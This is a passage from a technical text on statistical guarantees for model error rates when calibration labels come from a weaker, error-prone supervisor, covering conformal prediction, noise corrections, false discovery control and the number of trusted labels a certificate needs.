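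When the imitator answers everything, its proxy risk is 2.0 percent and the supervisor's error rate is 8.8 percent. Their sum, 10.8 percent, is above the true risk of 8.4 percent. With 1,000 calibration examples, the bound on proxy risk was about 3.4 percent, so the certified bound on true risk would be 12.2 percent. For the corrector, the sum is 17.8 percent, almost ten times its true risk of 1.8 percent. When the corrector is right and the supervisor is wrong, the sum counts the example twice, once as a disagreement and once as a supervisor error.

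If the user knows only the cap, the adjustment can't be smaller, because the data are consistent with a case where the supervisor is wrong on a share ε̄ of the answered inputs and the model repeats all of those mistakes. The true risk in that case is exactly R̃ + ε̄.

The adjusted bound is never below the supervisor's error rate on the answered inputs, so the method can't show that a strong model is more accurate than its supervisor.

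A lower limit on the supervisor's error rate is useful for a different purpose. If the supervisor is wrong on a share ε of the inputs and the model disagrees with it on only a share R̃, the model must repeat some of the mistakes, and

$$R \ge \varepsilon - \tilde R.$$

A user who knows that the supervisor errs on 8.8 percent of inputs can conclude that the imitator errs on at least 6.8 percent, because it agrees with the supervisor too often to have a lower error rate. The user can therefore reject a claimed error rate of 5 percent. The same inequality does not rule out any error rate for the corrector, whose proxy risk is 9.0 percent.

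### Adjusting the miss rate of prediction sets

As shown earlier, coverage of the true label and coverage of the weak label differ by at most the supervisor's error rate. To get true coverage of at least 1 − α, the user can run split conformal prediction with a smaller miss rate, α − ε̄. Here ε̄ is now a cap on the supervisor's error rate over all inputs. With a 90 percent target and a cap of 8.8 percent, the procedure has to cover 98.8 percent of the weak labels. If the cap is α or more, the user has to return every label.

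Published versions of this adjustment use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bounded the coverage lost when calibration and future examples are not exchangeable. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the i-th example and the new one swapped. For ordinary conformal prediction, the bound is

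$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

Barber and colleagues also show that, for independent examples, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between a single calibration example and the new one. If that distance is at most ε, a procedure run at miss rate α′ has coverage of at least 1 − α′ − 2nε/(n+1). Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

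$$\alpha' = \alpha - \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varepsilon.$$

The 2022 preprint by Einbinder and colleagues writes this correction with a plus sign, as α′ = α + nε/(n+1). The journal version changes the factor to 2 but keeps the plus sign. Both versions cite the bound above, which is a loss of coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes it with a minus sign, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also describes it as a loss. With a plus sign, worse labels would lead to smaller prediction sets.

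A simple case shows that the plus sign is a mistake. If every weak label is correct, the distance is zero, so any positive ε satisfies the assumption. With α = 0.10, ε = 0.02 and a large calibration set, the journal's formula gives a miss rate of about 0.14. Without tied scores, the sets cover about 86 percent of true labels instead of the guaranteed 90 percent. The corrected formula gives a miss rate of about 0.06.

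The factor of 2 is also unnecessary for split conformal prediction with weak labels. It arises because swapping two examples changes the sequence in two places. But the threshold doesn't depend on the new example, so we can hold it fixed and compare only the new example's true label with its weak label. The correction is then ε instead of 2ε. In the two-region example, correcting by 2ε would mean subtracting 17.6 points from a 10 percent miss rate, which gives a negative number.

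The distance has to be between whole examples, each an input with its label. Einbinder and colleagues write it as a distance between Y and Ỹ, which a reader could take to mean a distance between overall label frequencies. Suppose half the true labels in a task are "yes" and the supervisor always gives the opposite answer. The true and weak label frequencies are then identical, although every weak label is wrong.

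Einbinder and colleagues doubt that the adjustment is very useful, because the distance is badly behaved and hard to estimate without clean labels. In classification, if each input has one true label, the distance between whole examples is the supervisor's error rate. With numerical labels, even tiny errors can make the distance 1, its maximum. For example, if the input fixes the true value and a grader's marks have continuous random errors of a hundredth of a point, the marks are almost never exactly right, so the distance is 1. A stronger version of the bound by Barber and colleagues compares the nonconformity scores instead of whole examples, and such tiny errors usually change the distribution of scores very little.

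The method also allows weights on the calibration examples. If two supervisors labelled the calibration set, the user could give less weight to the less reliable one's labels. But the weights must be fixed without looking at the data, so the bound doesn't apply if the user reduces an example's weight because it looks hard.

### Why an average cap is not enough for selective prediction

An average error rate over all inputs is enough for the conformal adjustment because coverage is also an average over all inputs. A certificate for selective risk needs a cap on the answered inputs, where the supervisor's error rate can be well above its average. If the supervisor errs on at most a share e of all inputs and the model answers a share a, the cap in the worst case is e/a, so

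$$R \le \tilde R + \frac{e}{a}.$$

If e is 2 percent, the adjustment is 2 points when the model answers every input and 10 points when it answers a fifth of them. Abstaining more often usually makes a risk target easier to meet, but here it also increases the adjustment the user has to add.

The worst case is plausible. Suppose a cheap program handles most of the easy inputs in the two-region example and passes the rest to the capable model. The capable model then answers all the hard inputs and one in sixteen of the easy ones, which together make up a quarter of all inputs. The supervisor's error rate is 8.8 percent overall but 32 percent on the inputs that reach the capable model.

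The threshold search decides which inputs the model answers, so a cap that the user has justified at one threshold may fail at a more permissive one that admits more hard inputs. The cap e/a avoids this problem because e covers all inputs and the acceptance rate a at each threshold doesn't depend on the labels. The user can also avoid dividing by a by using conformal risk control to bound the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer. That share is at most aR̃ + e, so abstaining more often doesn't increase the adjustment e.

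### What could justify a cap

Because of the two-worlds argument, evidence for a cap must come from outside the weak labels. Agreement among several supervisors is not enough, since models that answer wrongly often choose the same wrong option. A supervisor's stated confidence is not enough either, unless someone has checked it against true answers on similar inputs.

A supervisor's record on a benchmark with known answers is more informative, but it applies to new inputs only if the supervisor is about as accurate on them. This is doubtful where people need weak supervision most, because questions with known answers are likely to be easier than questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. In Han and colleagues' experiments on action recognition and images, thresholds calibrated separately for each class in the old environment worked after some environment changes and failed after others.

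How the labels are produced can sometimes justify a low cap. A supervisor that runs a formal proof checker can be wrong only if the checker has a fault or the formal statement doesn't match the question. A supervisor that runs a program on a few test cases offers less assurance, because a faulty program may pass them all.

The most direct evidence is a set of trusted labels for a random sample of the answered inputs. A later section calculates how many labels the user needs. Other methods replace the cap with an assumption about how the errors arise, such as the noise models in the next section. Feldman and colleagues build on a method that uses privileged information, which is extra data available for the calibration examples but not for new inputs.

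A user who can't justify any cap on the grader's error rate can still report the largest cap under which the certificate would hold. In the chemistry example, the bound on proxy risk was 4.6 percent and the target was 5 percent, which leaves 0.4 percentage points for grader error. To make its claim, the company must therefore assume that the grader is wrong about at most one in 250 of the answered questions, even though the grader is worse at chemistry than the model it grades.

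## Correcting calibration with an estimate of the supervisor's error rates

A cap on the supervisor's error rate makes the user allow for the worst case, in which the model repeats every mistake the supervisor makes. A user who knows more about how the mistakes arise can instead estimate their effect on the calibration results and subtract it. Most conformal methods for noisy labels do this under one assumption: among inputs with the same true label, the supervisor's answer doesn't depend on the input. In symbols,

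$$P(\tilde Y = k \mid Y = j,\ X = x) = T_{jk} \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The numbers T_jk make up the supervisor's confusion matrix. The noise must be class-conditional, meaning that the error rates depend only on the true label. For example, if the supervisor mistakes cats for dogs 10 percent of the time, it does so as often on sharp photographs as on blurred ones. The simplest case is uniform noise, which is the random relabelling from the section on coverage, with K possible labels and replacement probability ε.

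Because the model's answer depends only on the input, the assumption implies that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the model's among inputs with the same true label. The two can still both be wrong on the same input, but only by chance.

The assumption holds when someone adds the errors on purpose. Some privacy schemes replace a fixed share of people's answers with random ones, so nobody can be sure of any individual's true answer, and the user knows ε exactly. The assumption is harder to defend for ordinary labelling mistakes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a thesis largely about medical imaging, traces label noise to ambiguous images, to disagreements between physicians, and to software that extracts labels from radiology reports. An ambiguous image should be mislabelled more often than a clear image of the same disease, which the assumption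 rules out.

### Prediction sets under uniform noise

For a threshold q, let F(q) be the true coverage, F̃(q) the coverage of weak labels, and Fʳ(q) the probability that the prediction set contains a label picked at random. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, estimate the true coverage with a rearranged form of the equation given earlier for random label errors:

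$$F(q) = \frac{\tilde F(q) - \varepsilon F^r(q)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The user can estimate every term on the right-hand side. F̃(q) is the share of calibration examples whose prediction sets contain the weak label, and Fʳ(q) is the average set size divided by K, which requires no labels. The user then looks for a threshold q at which the estimate of F(q) equals 1 − α.

Suppose there are 100 possible labels and ε is 0.2. At some threshold, the prediction sets hold two labels on average and contain the weak label 72.4 percent of the time. The estimated true coverage is (0.724 − 0.2 × 0.02)/0.8, or 90 percent, so a user with a 90 percent target can stop there. Without the correction, the user would keep raising the threshold until the sets contained 90 percent of the weak labels.

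The estimate is a difference between two increasing functions, so it can fall as q rises. Penso and colleagues therefore check a grid of thresholds and take the largest solution. They prove that any solution lies between two quantiles of the weak-label scores, about the 72nd and 92nd percentiles in this example.

They also allow for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the estimated coverage is within

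$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true coverage at every threshold. If the user adds this margin to the target, the result is a certificate for the deployed prediction sets. With 10,000 calibration examples, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

A similar correction works for any invertible confusion matrix T. Let M_q be the matrix whose entry in row l and column i is the share of calibration examples that have weak label i and a prediction set containing label l. The estimated coverage is the sum of the diagonal entries of M_q T⁻¹.

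### A separate correction for each class

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, aim for a stronger guarantee, coverage of at least 1 − α within every class. Their starting point is a quantity they call the coverage inflation factor. Let F_k(t) be the share of inputs with true label k whose score for label k is at most t, and let F̃_k(t) be the same share among inputs with weak label k. The factor is

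$$\Delta_k(t) = F_k(t) - \tilde F_k(t).$$

If the user calibrates each class separately on weak labels, with threshold τ_k for class k, then coverage of that class is at least 1 − α + E[Δ_k(τ_k)]. This holds for any kind of label error. The last term can be negative, and coverage may then fall short of the 1 − α target.

The assumption about errors makes it possible to estimate the factor. It implies that the inputs with weak label k are a mixture of the true classes, in proportions M_kl = P(Y = l | Ỹ = k). The matrix M describes the supervisor's errors in the opposite direction from the confusion matrix, since it gives the probability of each true label once the weak label is known. If V is the inverse of M, then

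$$\Delta_k(t) = (V_{kk}-1)\,\tilde F_k(t) + \sum_{l\neq k} V_{kl}\,\tilde F_{l}^{\,k}(t),$$

where F̃ₗᵏ(t) is the share of inputs with weak label l whose score for label k is at most t. The user can count all of these shares in the calibration data.

Suppose there are two classes and 10 percent of the weak labels in each are wrong. V then has 1.125 on the diagonal and −0.125 elsewhere. At some threshold for class 1, the scores of 88 percent of the inputs with weak label 1 and 20 percent of those with weak label 2 are low enough to be covered. The inflation factor is 0.125 × 0.88 − 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.085, so the true coverage of class 1 is 88 + 8.5 = 96.5 percent, and a user who needs only 90 percent can lower the threshold.

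For each class, Sesia and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which the observed coverage plus the estimated inflation factor reaches 1 − α plus a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 calibration examples per class, the margin is about 3.6 points in this example. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and requires no assumption about the classifier's accuracy.

They recommend a more permissive variant that uses the lower of the corrected and ordinary thresholds. Its guarantee requires, roughly, that ignoring the label noise would never cause under-coverage. This assumption is reasonable for random errors, but with a weak supervisor the main danger is that ignoring the noise does cause under-coverage.

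Sesia and colleagues tested the variant on CIFAR-10H, using one annotator's label per image, as Einbinder and colleagues had, but taking the original CIFAR-10 labels as true. They assumed uniform noise, although people's mistakes on photographs are unlikely to follow that pattern. The ordinary method produced larger sets than necessary, while the corrected sets met the 90 percent target and became smaller as the calibration set grew from 500 to 9,500 images. However, the classifier was trained on the original labels of other images, so it could not have learned to imitate the annotators.

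### Guarantees with many classes

Penso et al. compared their method with those of Sesia et al. and Clarkson et al. on four image benchmarks. They added uniform noise with ε = 0.2 to the calibration labels and set a 90 percent coverage target. The table shows the average number of labels per prediction set with the one-minus-probability score. The three rightmost columns include each method's margin for sampling error.

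| Benchmark (number of classes) | True labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Corrected, no margin | Penso | Sesia | Clarkson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 2.0 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 3.8 | 98.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 200 | 200 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 3.6 | 501.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without a margin, the correction produces sets of nearly the same size as calibrating with true labels does, and coverage stays within a percentage point of 90 percent on all four benchmarks. The differences between the methods come from their margins. On ImageNet, these are 1.9 points for Penso and colleagues, 46.6 for Sesia and colleagues, and 17.7 for Clarkson and colleagues. A margin above 10 points raises a 90 percent target past 100 percent, so the sets have to include every label.

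Those two methods have larger margins because they estimate a separate score distribution for each class. With 25,000 calibration images and 1,000 classes, ImageNet provides only about 25 images per class. Under uniform noise, Penso and colleagues need only two averages over the whole calibration set, so their margin doesn't depend on the number of classes. They acknowledge that this advantage disappears with a general confusion matrix, for which none of the available margins is effective.

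The guarantees also differ, since Penso and colleagues' holds for nearly every calibration set and the other two hold on average. The comparison used uniform noise with a known rate, so the results don't show how the methods perform when label errors depend on the image.

### Selecting answers with a limit on false discoveries

For selective answering, researchers have developed similar corrections to control the false discovery rate. Suppose a model has answered a batch of new questions and the user wants to publish only some of the answers. The false discovery rate is

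$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of wrong answers selected}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of answers selected})}\right].$$

The expectation is over calibration sets and batches, so this guarantee is weaker than a certificate. With large samples, the false discovery rate is close to the selective risk at the chosen threshold.

In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) first examine how wrong labels affect existing methods. One of these, PSP, ranks the answers by an uncertainty score. For each cutoff, it estimates how many answers in the new batch are both wrong and below the cutoff, using the share of calibration answers that are. It then selects as many answers as possible while keeping the estimated share of wrong answers among them at or below a target α.

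With weak labels, PSP counts the model's disagreements with those labels instead of its errors. In large samples, the false discovery rate is then about α multiplied by R/R̃, the ratio of selective risk to proxy risk at the cutoff. Yu and colleagues prove an upper bound that reflects this comparison. They also show that random flips of binary labels make PSP too conservative, provided the model is usually right and is more confident when it is right. If a model is wrong 1.8 percent of the time and random flips raise its disagreement rate to 10.3 percent, a 5 percent target produces a false discovery rate below 0.9 percent.

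Errors in numerical scores can make a selection method miss good candidates or select too many bad ones. Yu and colleagues simulated a method for selecting candidates whose values exceed a threshold, and added noise to the 1,000 calibration values. Noise that averaged zero reduced the method's power, its ability to find the candidates that really exceed the threshold, by more than 20 percent. Noise that raised the values by 0.5 on average pushed the false discovery rate well above its target. A grader who consistently overrates a model's answers would have the same effect.

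### Reweighting the disagreements

Robust Conformalized Selection, Yu and colleagues' alternative, turns a count of disagreements into an estimated count of errors. It proceeds in four steps.

1. Group the calibration inputs and the new inputs by the label k that the model gives them.
2. Give each calibration input in group k the weight

$$w_k(x) = \frac{P(Y\neq k\mid X=x)}{P(\tilde Y\neq k\mid X=x)},$$

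which is the probability that the model's answer is wrong divided by the probability that the supervisor disagrees with it.

3. For each cutoff, add up the weights of the disagreements below it in each group. Multiply each total by the ratio of new inputs to calibration inputs in that group, and add the results. This estimates the number of wrong answers among the new ones.
4. Choose the most permissive cutoff at which this number, divided by the number of new answers selected, is at most α.

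Within one group, the inputs where the supervisor disagrees with the model have a different distribution from those where the model is wrong. This difference is called covariate shift, and the standard remedy is reweighting. Grouping by predicted label makes reweighting possible because every answer in group k is wrong exactly when the true label isn't k.

Suppose 5 percent of patients have a disease, and the supervisor misses 40 percent of them but never labels a healthy patient as ill. A model that labels everyone healthy is wrong on 5 percent of patients but disagrees with the supervisor on only 3 percent. If the supervisor misses severe and mild cases equally often, the weight is 1/0.6 for every patient who might be ill, and multiplying 3 percent by this weight gives the true error rate of 5 percent.

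Yu and colleagues prove that, with known and bounded weights, the false discovery rate is at most α in the limit as the calibration set and batch grow. The method also selects as many correct answers as any cutoff on the same uncertainty score could at that target. The false discovery bound still holds with estimated weights if the estimates come from separate data and converge to the true weights. Yu and colleagues don't bound how far the rate could exceed α at a given sample size.

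Under uniform noise, the weights aren't necessary. The user can run the uncorrected procedure and allow a disagreement rate of

$$\alpha + \varepsilon\left(1-\alpha-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

among the selected answers.

In simulations with four classes and a 10 percent target, the method kept the false discovery rate close to the target and selected many more right answers than PSP. It didn't need precise knowledge of the noise. When the true ε was 0.1, assuming a value as low as 0.05 kept the false discovery rate under control and only reduced the number of right answers selected. When mistakes occurred only within two pairs of classes, assuming uniform noise reduced that number only slightly.

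Yu and colleagues also tested the corrected method on CIFAR-10H, with a 5 percent target for the false discovery rate, and on California census records whose income labels they had randomly altered to imitate a privacy scheme. In both tests, it selected more correct answers than the uncorrected methods and kept the false discovery rate under control. As in the test by Sesia and colleagues, the CIFAR-10H classifier was trained on labels other than the annotators'. The classifier in the simulations did learn from noisy labels, but their errors were random within each class, so it had no systematic mistakes to copy.

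### Models that look better on weak labels than on true ones

Yu and colleagues remark that a classifier should not be more accurate on noisy labels than on true ones, so its true error rate should not exceed its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels. They use this to set aside the case where the target error rate is at or above the disagreement rate, since the user could then meet the target by accepting every answer.

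The imitator in the two-region example is a counterexample to the remark. Its proxy risk is 2.0 percent, and with a 5 percent target it belongs to the case that Yu and colleagues set aside as trivial. Yet accepting all its answers gives a false discovery rate equal to its true risk, 8.4 percent. The model that calls every patient healthy is another counterexample, even though the supervisor's errors there depend only on the true label. Reweighting corrects the estimate for that model because its errors and the supervisor's are independent among sick patients.

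It doesn't do so for the imitator. Suppose the user knows that the supervisor is wrong on 8.8 percent of all inputs and treats these mistakes as random flips. For two labels, this is uniform noise with ε = 0.176, because half of the random replacements happen to be right. Solving the earlier formula for the proxy risk under random flips gives

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - 0.088}{1 - 0.176}.$$

| | Proxy risk | Estimated true risk | Actual true risk |
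|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 2.0% | −8.3% | 8.4% |
| Corrector | 9.0% | 0.24% | 1.8% |

The imitator's estimated error rate is negative, which is impossible, so the assumption is false and the model must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would hide that the assumption failed and give the model an estimated error rate of zero.

The corrector's estimate of 0.24 percent is also wrong, too low by a factor of more than seven, but it doesn't look suspicious. In a small calibration set, sampling error hides the problem. With 10,000 weak labels, however, the 95 percent upper bound on the corrected estimate would be about 0.8 percent, less than half the true risk.

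Under the worst-case limits, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 17.8 percent. The correction gives an estimate near the bottom of this range because it assumes that an accurate model shares almost none of the supervisor's mistakes, and so attributes nearly all the disagreements to supervisor error.

With a 5 percent target, the corrected selection rule allows disagreement on up to 12.9 percent of the selected answers. This lets the corrector answer every question instead of abstaining on many hard ones. But the rule also accepts all of the imitator's answers, and would do so even with a target of zero, because it would still allow 8.8 percent disagreement.

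Prediction sets fail in the same way. When the imitator returns one label per input, the formula of Penso and colleagues estimates true coverage at 108.3 percent. Because this exceeds the 98 percent target, the method lowers the threshold. If the imitator is more confident on every easy input than on any hard one, and its confidence on hard inputs doesn't predict agreement, about half of the hard inputs get empty sets. The correction then reduces true coverage from 91.6 percent to about 85.5 percent.

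### Estimating the confusion matrix

So far we have assumed that the user knows the supervisor's error rates. If some examples have both weak and trusted labels, the user can estimate the confusion matrix by counting how often the supervisor gives each label to examples of each true class. A later section covers how to combine the two kinds of label.

Sesia and colleagues describe a method that works even if no example has both a true and a weak label. The user first trains an auxiliary classifier on part of the weakly labelled data. On a small trusted set, the user measures how often this classifier predicts each label for each true class, which gives a table Q. On a larger weakly labelled set, the user measures how often it predicts each label for each weak label, which gives a table Q̃. If the classifier's errors are independent of the supervisor's within each true class, then Q̃ = MQ,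 and the user can solve for M.

An auxiliary classifier that learns from weak labels may become an imitator. Suppose it is the imitator from the two-region example, with equally common classes and errors that are symmetric between them. It then matches 98 percent of the weak labels and 91.6 percent of the true ones, and solving for M gives a supervisor error rate of −7.7 percent. Using the corrector instead gives 7.5 percent. The true rate is 8.8 percent. Trusted labels don't fix the problem, because solving for M relies on the same independence assumption as the correction.

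Other methods use only weak labels. The most common relies on anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to a particular class. If an image is certainly a cat, the probabilities of its possible weak labels form the cat row of the confusion matrix. The user has to find such inputs and estimate the weak-label probabilities at a single point, which can take a lot of data. For fairly smooth probabilities (smoothness 1, in the usual measure) that depend on ten features, the best possible error with n examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/12), so halving it requires about 4,000 times as many examples.

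In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) select a group of inputs for each class to avoid estimates at single points. For the class "cat", the method has three steps.

1. Use half of the weakly labelled data to train a score that separates inputs with the weak label "cat" from all others.
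2. On the other half, accept the inputs with the highest scores. Choose the cutoff that gives the largest share of "cat" labels among them, subject to a minimum number of accepted inputs.
3. Use the frequencies of the weak labels among the accepted inputs as the estimated error rates for cats.

If the method accepts 500 inputs and the supervisor labels 440 of them "cat", 45 "dog" and 15 "fox", it estimates that the supervisor labels a cat correctly 88 percent of the time. Accepting fewer inputs makes it more likely that they are all cats but increases the sampling error.

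For a selection rule fixed in advance, de Juan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, each estimated rate for class j is within

$$\frac{2}{g_j}\big(R_j + e_j\big) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{a_j}}$$

of the true one. Here a_j is the number of accepted inputs. R_j is the smallest share of inputs from other classes that any rule could achieve while accepting the required share of inputs. The term e_j measures how far the rule falls short of the best one for weak labels, and g_j is the gap between the probability of weak label j on inputs of class j and its highest probability on any other class.

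With two classes, 500 accepted inputs and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 12 percentage points, more than the 8.8 percent error rate the user wants to measure. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 74,000 accepted inputs per class. The actual errors may be much smaller than this bound. In experiments on handwritten digits and letters, they fell steadily as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's errors levelled off. De Juan and colleagues note that the method scales poorly to many classes and may work less well when some classes are rare.

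Selecting the most predictable labels would also make the method underestimate a weak supervisor's error rates, because the accepted inputs will mostly be easy ones, on which the supervisor makes few mistakes. De Juan and colleagues assume that error rates are the same on all inputs of a class, so their method would apply the rates from easy inputs to harder ones. In the two-region example, it would estimate an error rate of about 1 percent instead of 8.8 percent. The estimate could be even lower if the score learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes.

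With an error rate of 1 percent, the correction gives a risk of 1.0 percent for the imitator and 8.2 percent for the corrector. There is no longer a negative estimate to expose the false assumption, and the imitator now appears to be much the better model.

### What input-dependent errors would require

The correction can also let the supervisor's error rate vary between groups of inputs. Suppose the user knows which inputs are hard and that the supervisor is wrong on 1 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Correcting each group separately gives the corrector an estimated risk of 5 percent on hard inputs, which is exactly right because its errors there happen to be independent of the supervisor's. Its overall estimated risk is 1.0 percent, still below the true 1.8 percent, because it shares more errors with the supervisor on easy inputs than chance would produce.

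The imitator's estimated error rate on hard inputs is −170 percent. The supervisor's error rate is now correct in each region, but within the hard region the imitator's mistakes still depend on the supervisor's. Regional error rates are enough only if the two sets of mistakes are independent within each region and class. The correction also divides by 1 − 2η, where η is the supervisor's error rate. When η is 40 percent, the divisor is 0.2, so any sampling error in the disagreement rate becomes five times as large.

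Yu and colleagues' weights can in principle handle errors that depend on the input in any way, because the class-conditional assumption is used only to estimate them. For a task with two labels, the user would need the supervisor's error rate for each true label at every input. Their closest test used numerical values with random noise that was larger for some inputs than others, and they estimated the weights from the model's own score. The method performed well, but the noise averaged zero at every input, so the test didn't cover a supervisor that is consistently wrong about some inputs.

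The weights fail when the supervisor always gives the same wrong answer to an input and the model repeats it. The model is then certainly wrong, but the probability that it disagrees with the supervisor is zero. The weight would have to be infinite, which violates the condition for the guarantee, and the calibration set contains no disagreement on that input to reweight. If a supervisor always gives the same answer to the same input, its error rate at each input is either 0 or 1, so with two labels, a user who knew these rates would already know every true label.

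## How many trusted labels a guarantee needs

With trusted labels, the user needs no assumptions about the supervisor. If a better process labels a random sample of the cases the model will face, the user can calibrate on that sample alone, and the original guarantees hold.

The chemistry company could pay a chemist to mark a random sample of its model's answers. Once the company has fixed a cutoff, it can run the model first and send the chemist only questions the model answered. The chemist's time is expensive, so the company wants to know how few of the chemist's labels are enough, even before it tries to reduce that number by adding weak labels.

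### The fewest labels that can work

The best possible result is a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is b, the probability that n independent answers are all right is (1 − b)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the error rate at which this probability equals δ:

$$(1-b)^n = \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

To certify a target r\*, the user therefore needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − r\*) answers, rounded up. The table gives this minimum for δ = 0.05. The last column gives the minimum when the user searches 40 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, which tests each at level 0.05/40.

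| Target error rate | Error-free answers, one threshold | Error-free answers, 40 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 64 |
| 5% | 59 | 131 |
| 1% | 299 | 666 |

Searching for a threshold more than doubles the number of trusted labels needed. A user can avoid this by choosing a single threshold in advance, for example using weak labels, or by testing thresholds in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test.

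At 95 percent confidence, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact bound to safety tests of language models. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the rate of harmful outputs is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 percent. But a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of producing none in a 313-prompt test.

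### The chance that a good model passes

A model can meet the target and still fail the test. In the two-region example, the corrector has a true risk of 1.8 percent when it answers everything. To pass the test for a 5 percent target, it must make no errors on 59 trusted labels, which happens only 34 percent of the time. The imitator, with a true risk of 8.4 percent, passes 0.6 percent of the time. With trusted labels, the better model is more likely to pass, but most of the time the user can't certify either.

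A larger sample allows some errors. For a 5 percent target, the user needs 93 answers if one is wrong, 124 if two are wrong and 208 if five are wrong. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use this to calculate the probability that a model gets a certificate, which they call its availability. Let e\* be the largest number of errors among n answers that still keeps the upper bound at or below the target. A model with true risk r then gets a certificate with probability

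$$\pi = \sum_{j=0}^{e^*} \binom{n}{j} r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}.$$

The smallest sample that gives the corrector at least an 80 percent chance of passing is 208 labels. At that size, e\* is 5 and the corrector passes about 83 percent of the time.

The number of trusted labels needed depends most on the gap between the true risk and the target. It grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many labels. A user who knows roughly how accurate the model is can estimate this number before collecting any labels.

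The number of answered examples is also random if the user labels inputs before running the model. Priye and colleagues give the example of a model that answers half of all inputs and never makes a mistake. A guarantee at a 10 percent target needs 29 answered examples. A random sample of 58 inputs provides 29 on average, but about 45 percent of such samples provide fewer.

### Certificates that rarely appear

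Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested how much selective prediction can achieve with the number of labels an expert might produce by hand. Seven open language models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Several kinds of score, based on signals such as the model's word probabilities or internal activations, predicted whether each answer was right. Balaji then tried up to 20 candidate thresholds on each score, with δ = 0.10.

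With these settings, a certificate needs at least 51 error-free accepted answers for a 10 percent target and 104 for a 5 percent target. The calibration sets contained only 67 to 158 problems. At the 5 percent target, the average acceptance rate was at most about 0.1 percent for every model and score.

Balaji also set targets relative to each model's overall error rate. A target at or above that rate isn't useful, because the model could meet it by answering everything. With a target of three-quarters of that rate, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10 percent of calibration draws for 15 of the 21 main combinations of model and score.

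Rare certificates are less trustworthy than δ suggests. The guarantee limits how often a procedure issues a false certificate across all calibration draws, including those in which it issues none. Among the certificates that it does issue, the guarantee implies only that

$$P(\text{certificate is false} \mid \text{issued}) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

The imitator passes the 59-label test in only 0.6 percent of draws, well below the allowed 5 percent, but every certificate it receives is false. A user who kept drawing new samples until one passed would eventually certify it.

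Balaji found the same effect in simulations with known error rates. In one, with 78 labels and an 11 percent target, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4 percent of draws, and 69 percent of those certificates were false. Most of the false certificates missed the target only slightly, with a typical true risk of about 12 percent. Balaji recommends reporting how often the procedure issues a certificate alongside the acceptance rate.

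A better threshold search makes certificates more common. Balaji's version of Learn then Test uses training data to fix the thresholds. It starts at one that should accept enough examples to allow a few errors, typically about three times the minimum needed with no errors for the target above. This raised the share of draws with a certificate from 10 to 28 percent and the average acceptance rate from 5 to 16 percent.

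Further gains depend on how well the score ranks the answers, usually measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Balaji simulated a model with a 16 percent error rate and a 12 percent target. When the score ranked 76 percent of such pairs correctly, about 200 labels were enough to get a certificate in most draws, and about 500 to accept half of the answers. When it ranked only 66 percent correctly, even 3,000 labels were not enough to accept half of the answers.

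### Separate certificates for groups

Suppose the user in the two-region example knows which inputs are hard and wants a separate certificate for them. Hard inputs make up 20 percent of the total, so the user must label 295 random inputs on average to get 59 hard ones, and about 355 to be 95 percent sure of getting that many.

Even 59 would not be enough for the corrector, because its true risk on hard inputs is 5 percent, which leaves no margin below a 5 percent target. If the target were 10 percent, Priye and colleagues calculate that a model with a 5 percent true risk would need 179 answered examples for an 80 percent chance of a certificate. Since such examples make up 20 percent of the total, collecting 179 would take about 895 random inputs.

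Each group needs more trusted labels when there are more groups, because the user has to divide δ among them. The table gives Priye and colleagues' figures for the same target and true risk, with an overall δ of 0.05. The totals assume all groups are the same size.

| Groups | Answered examples per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

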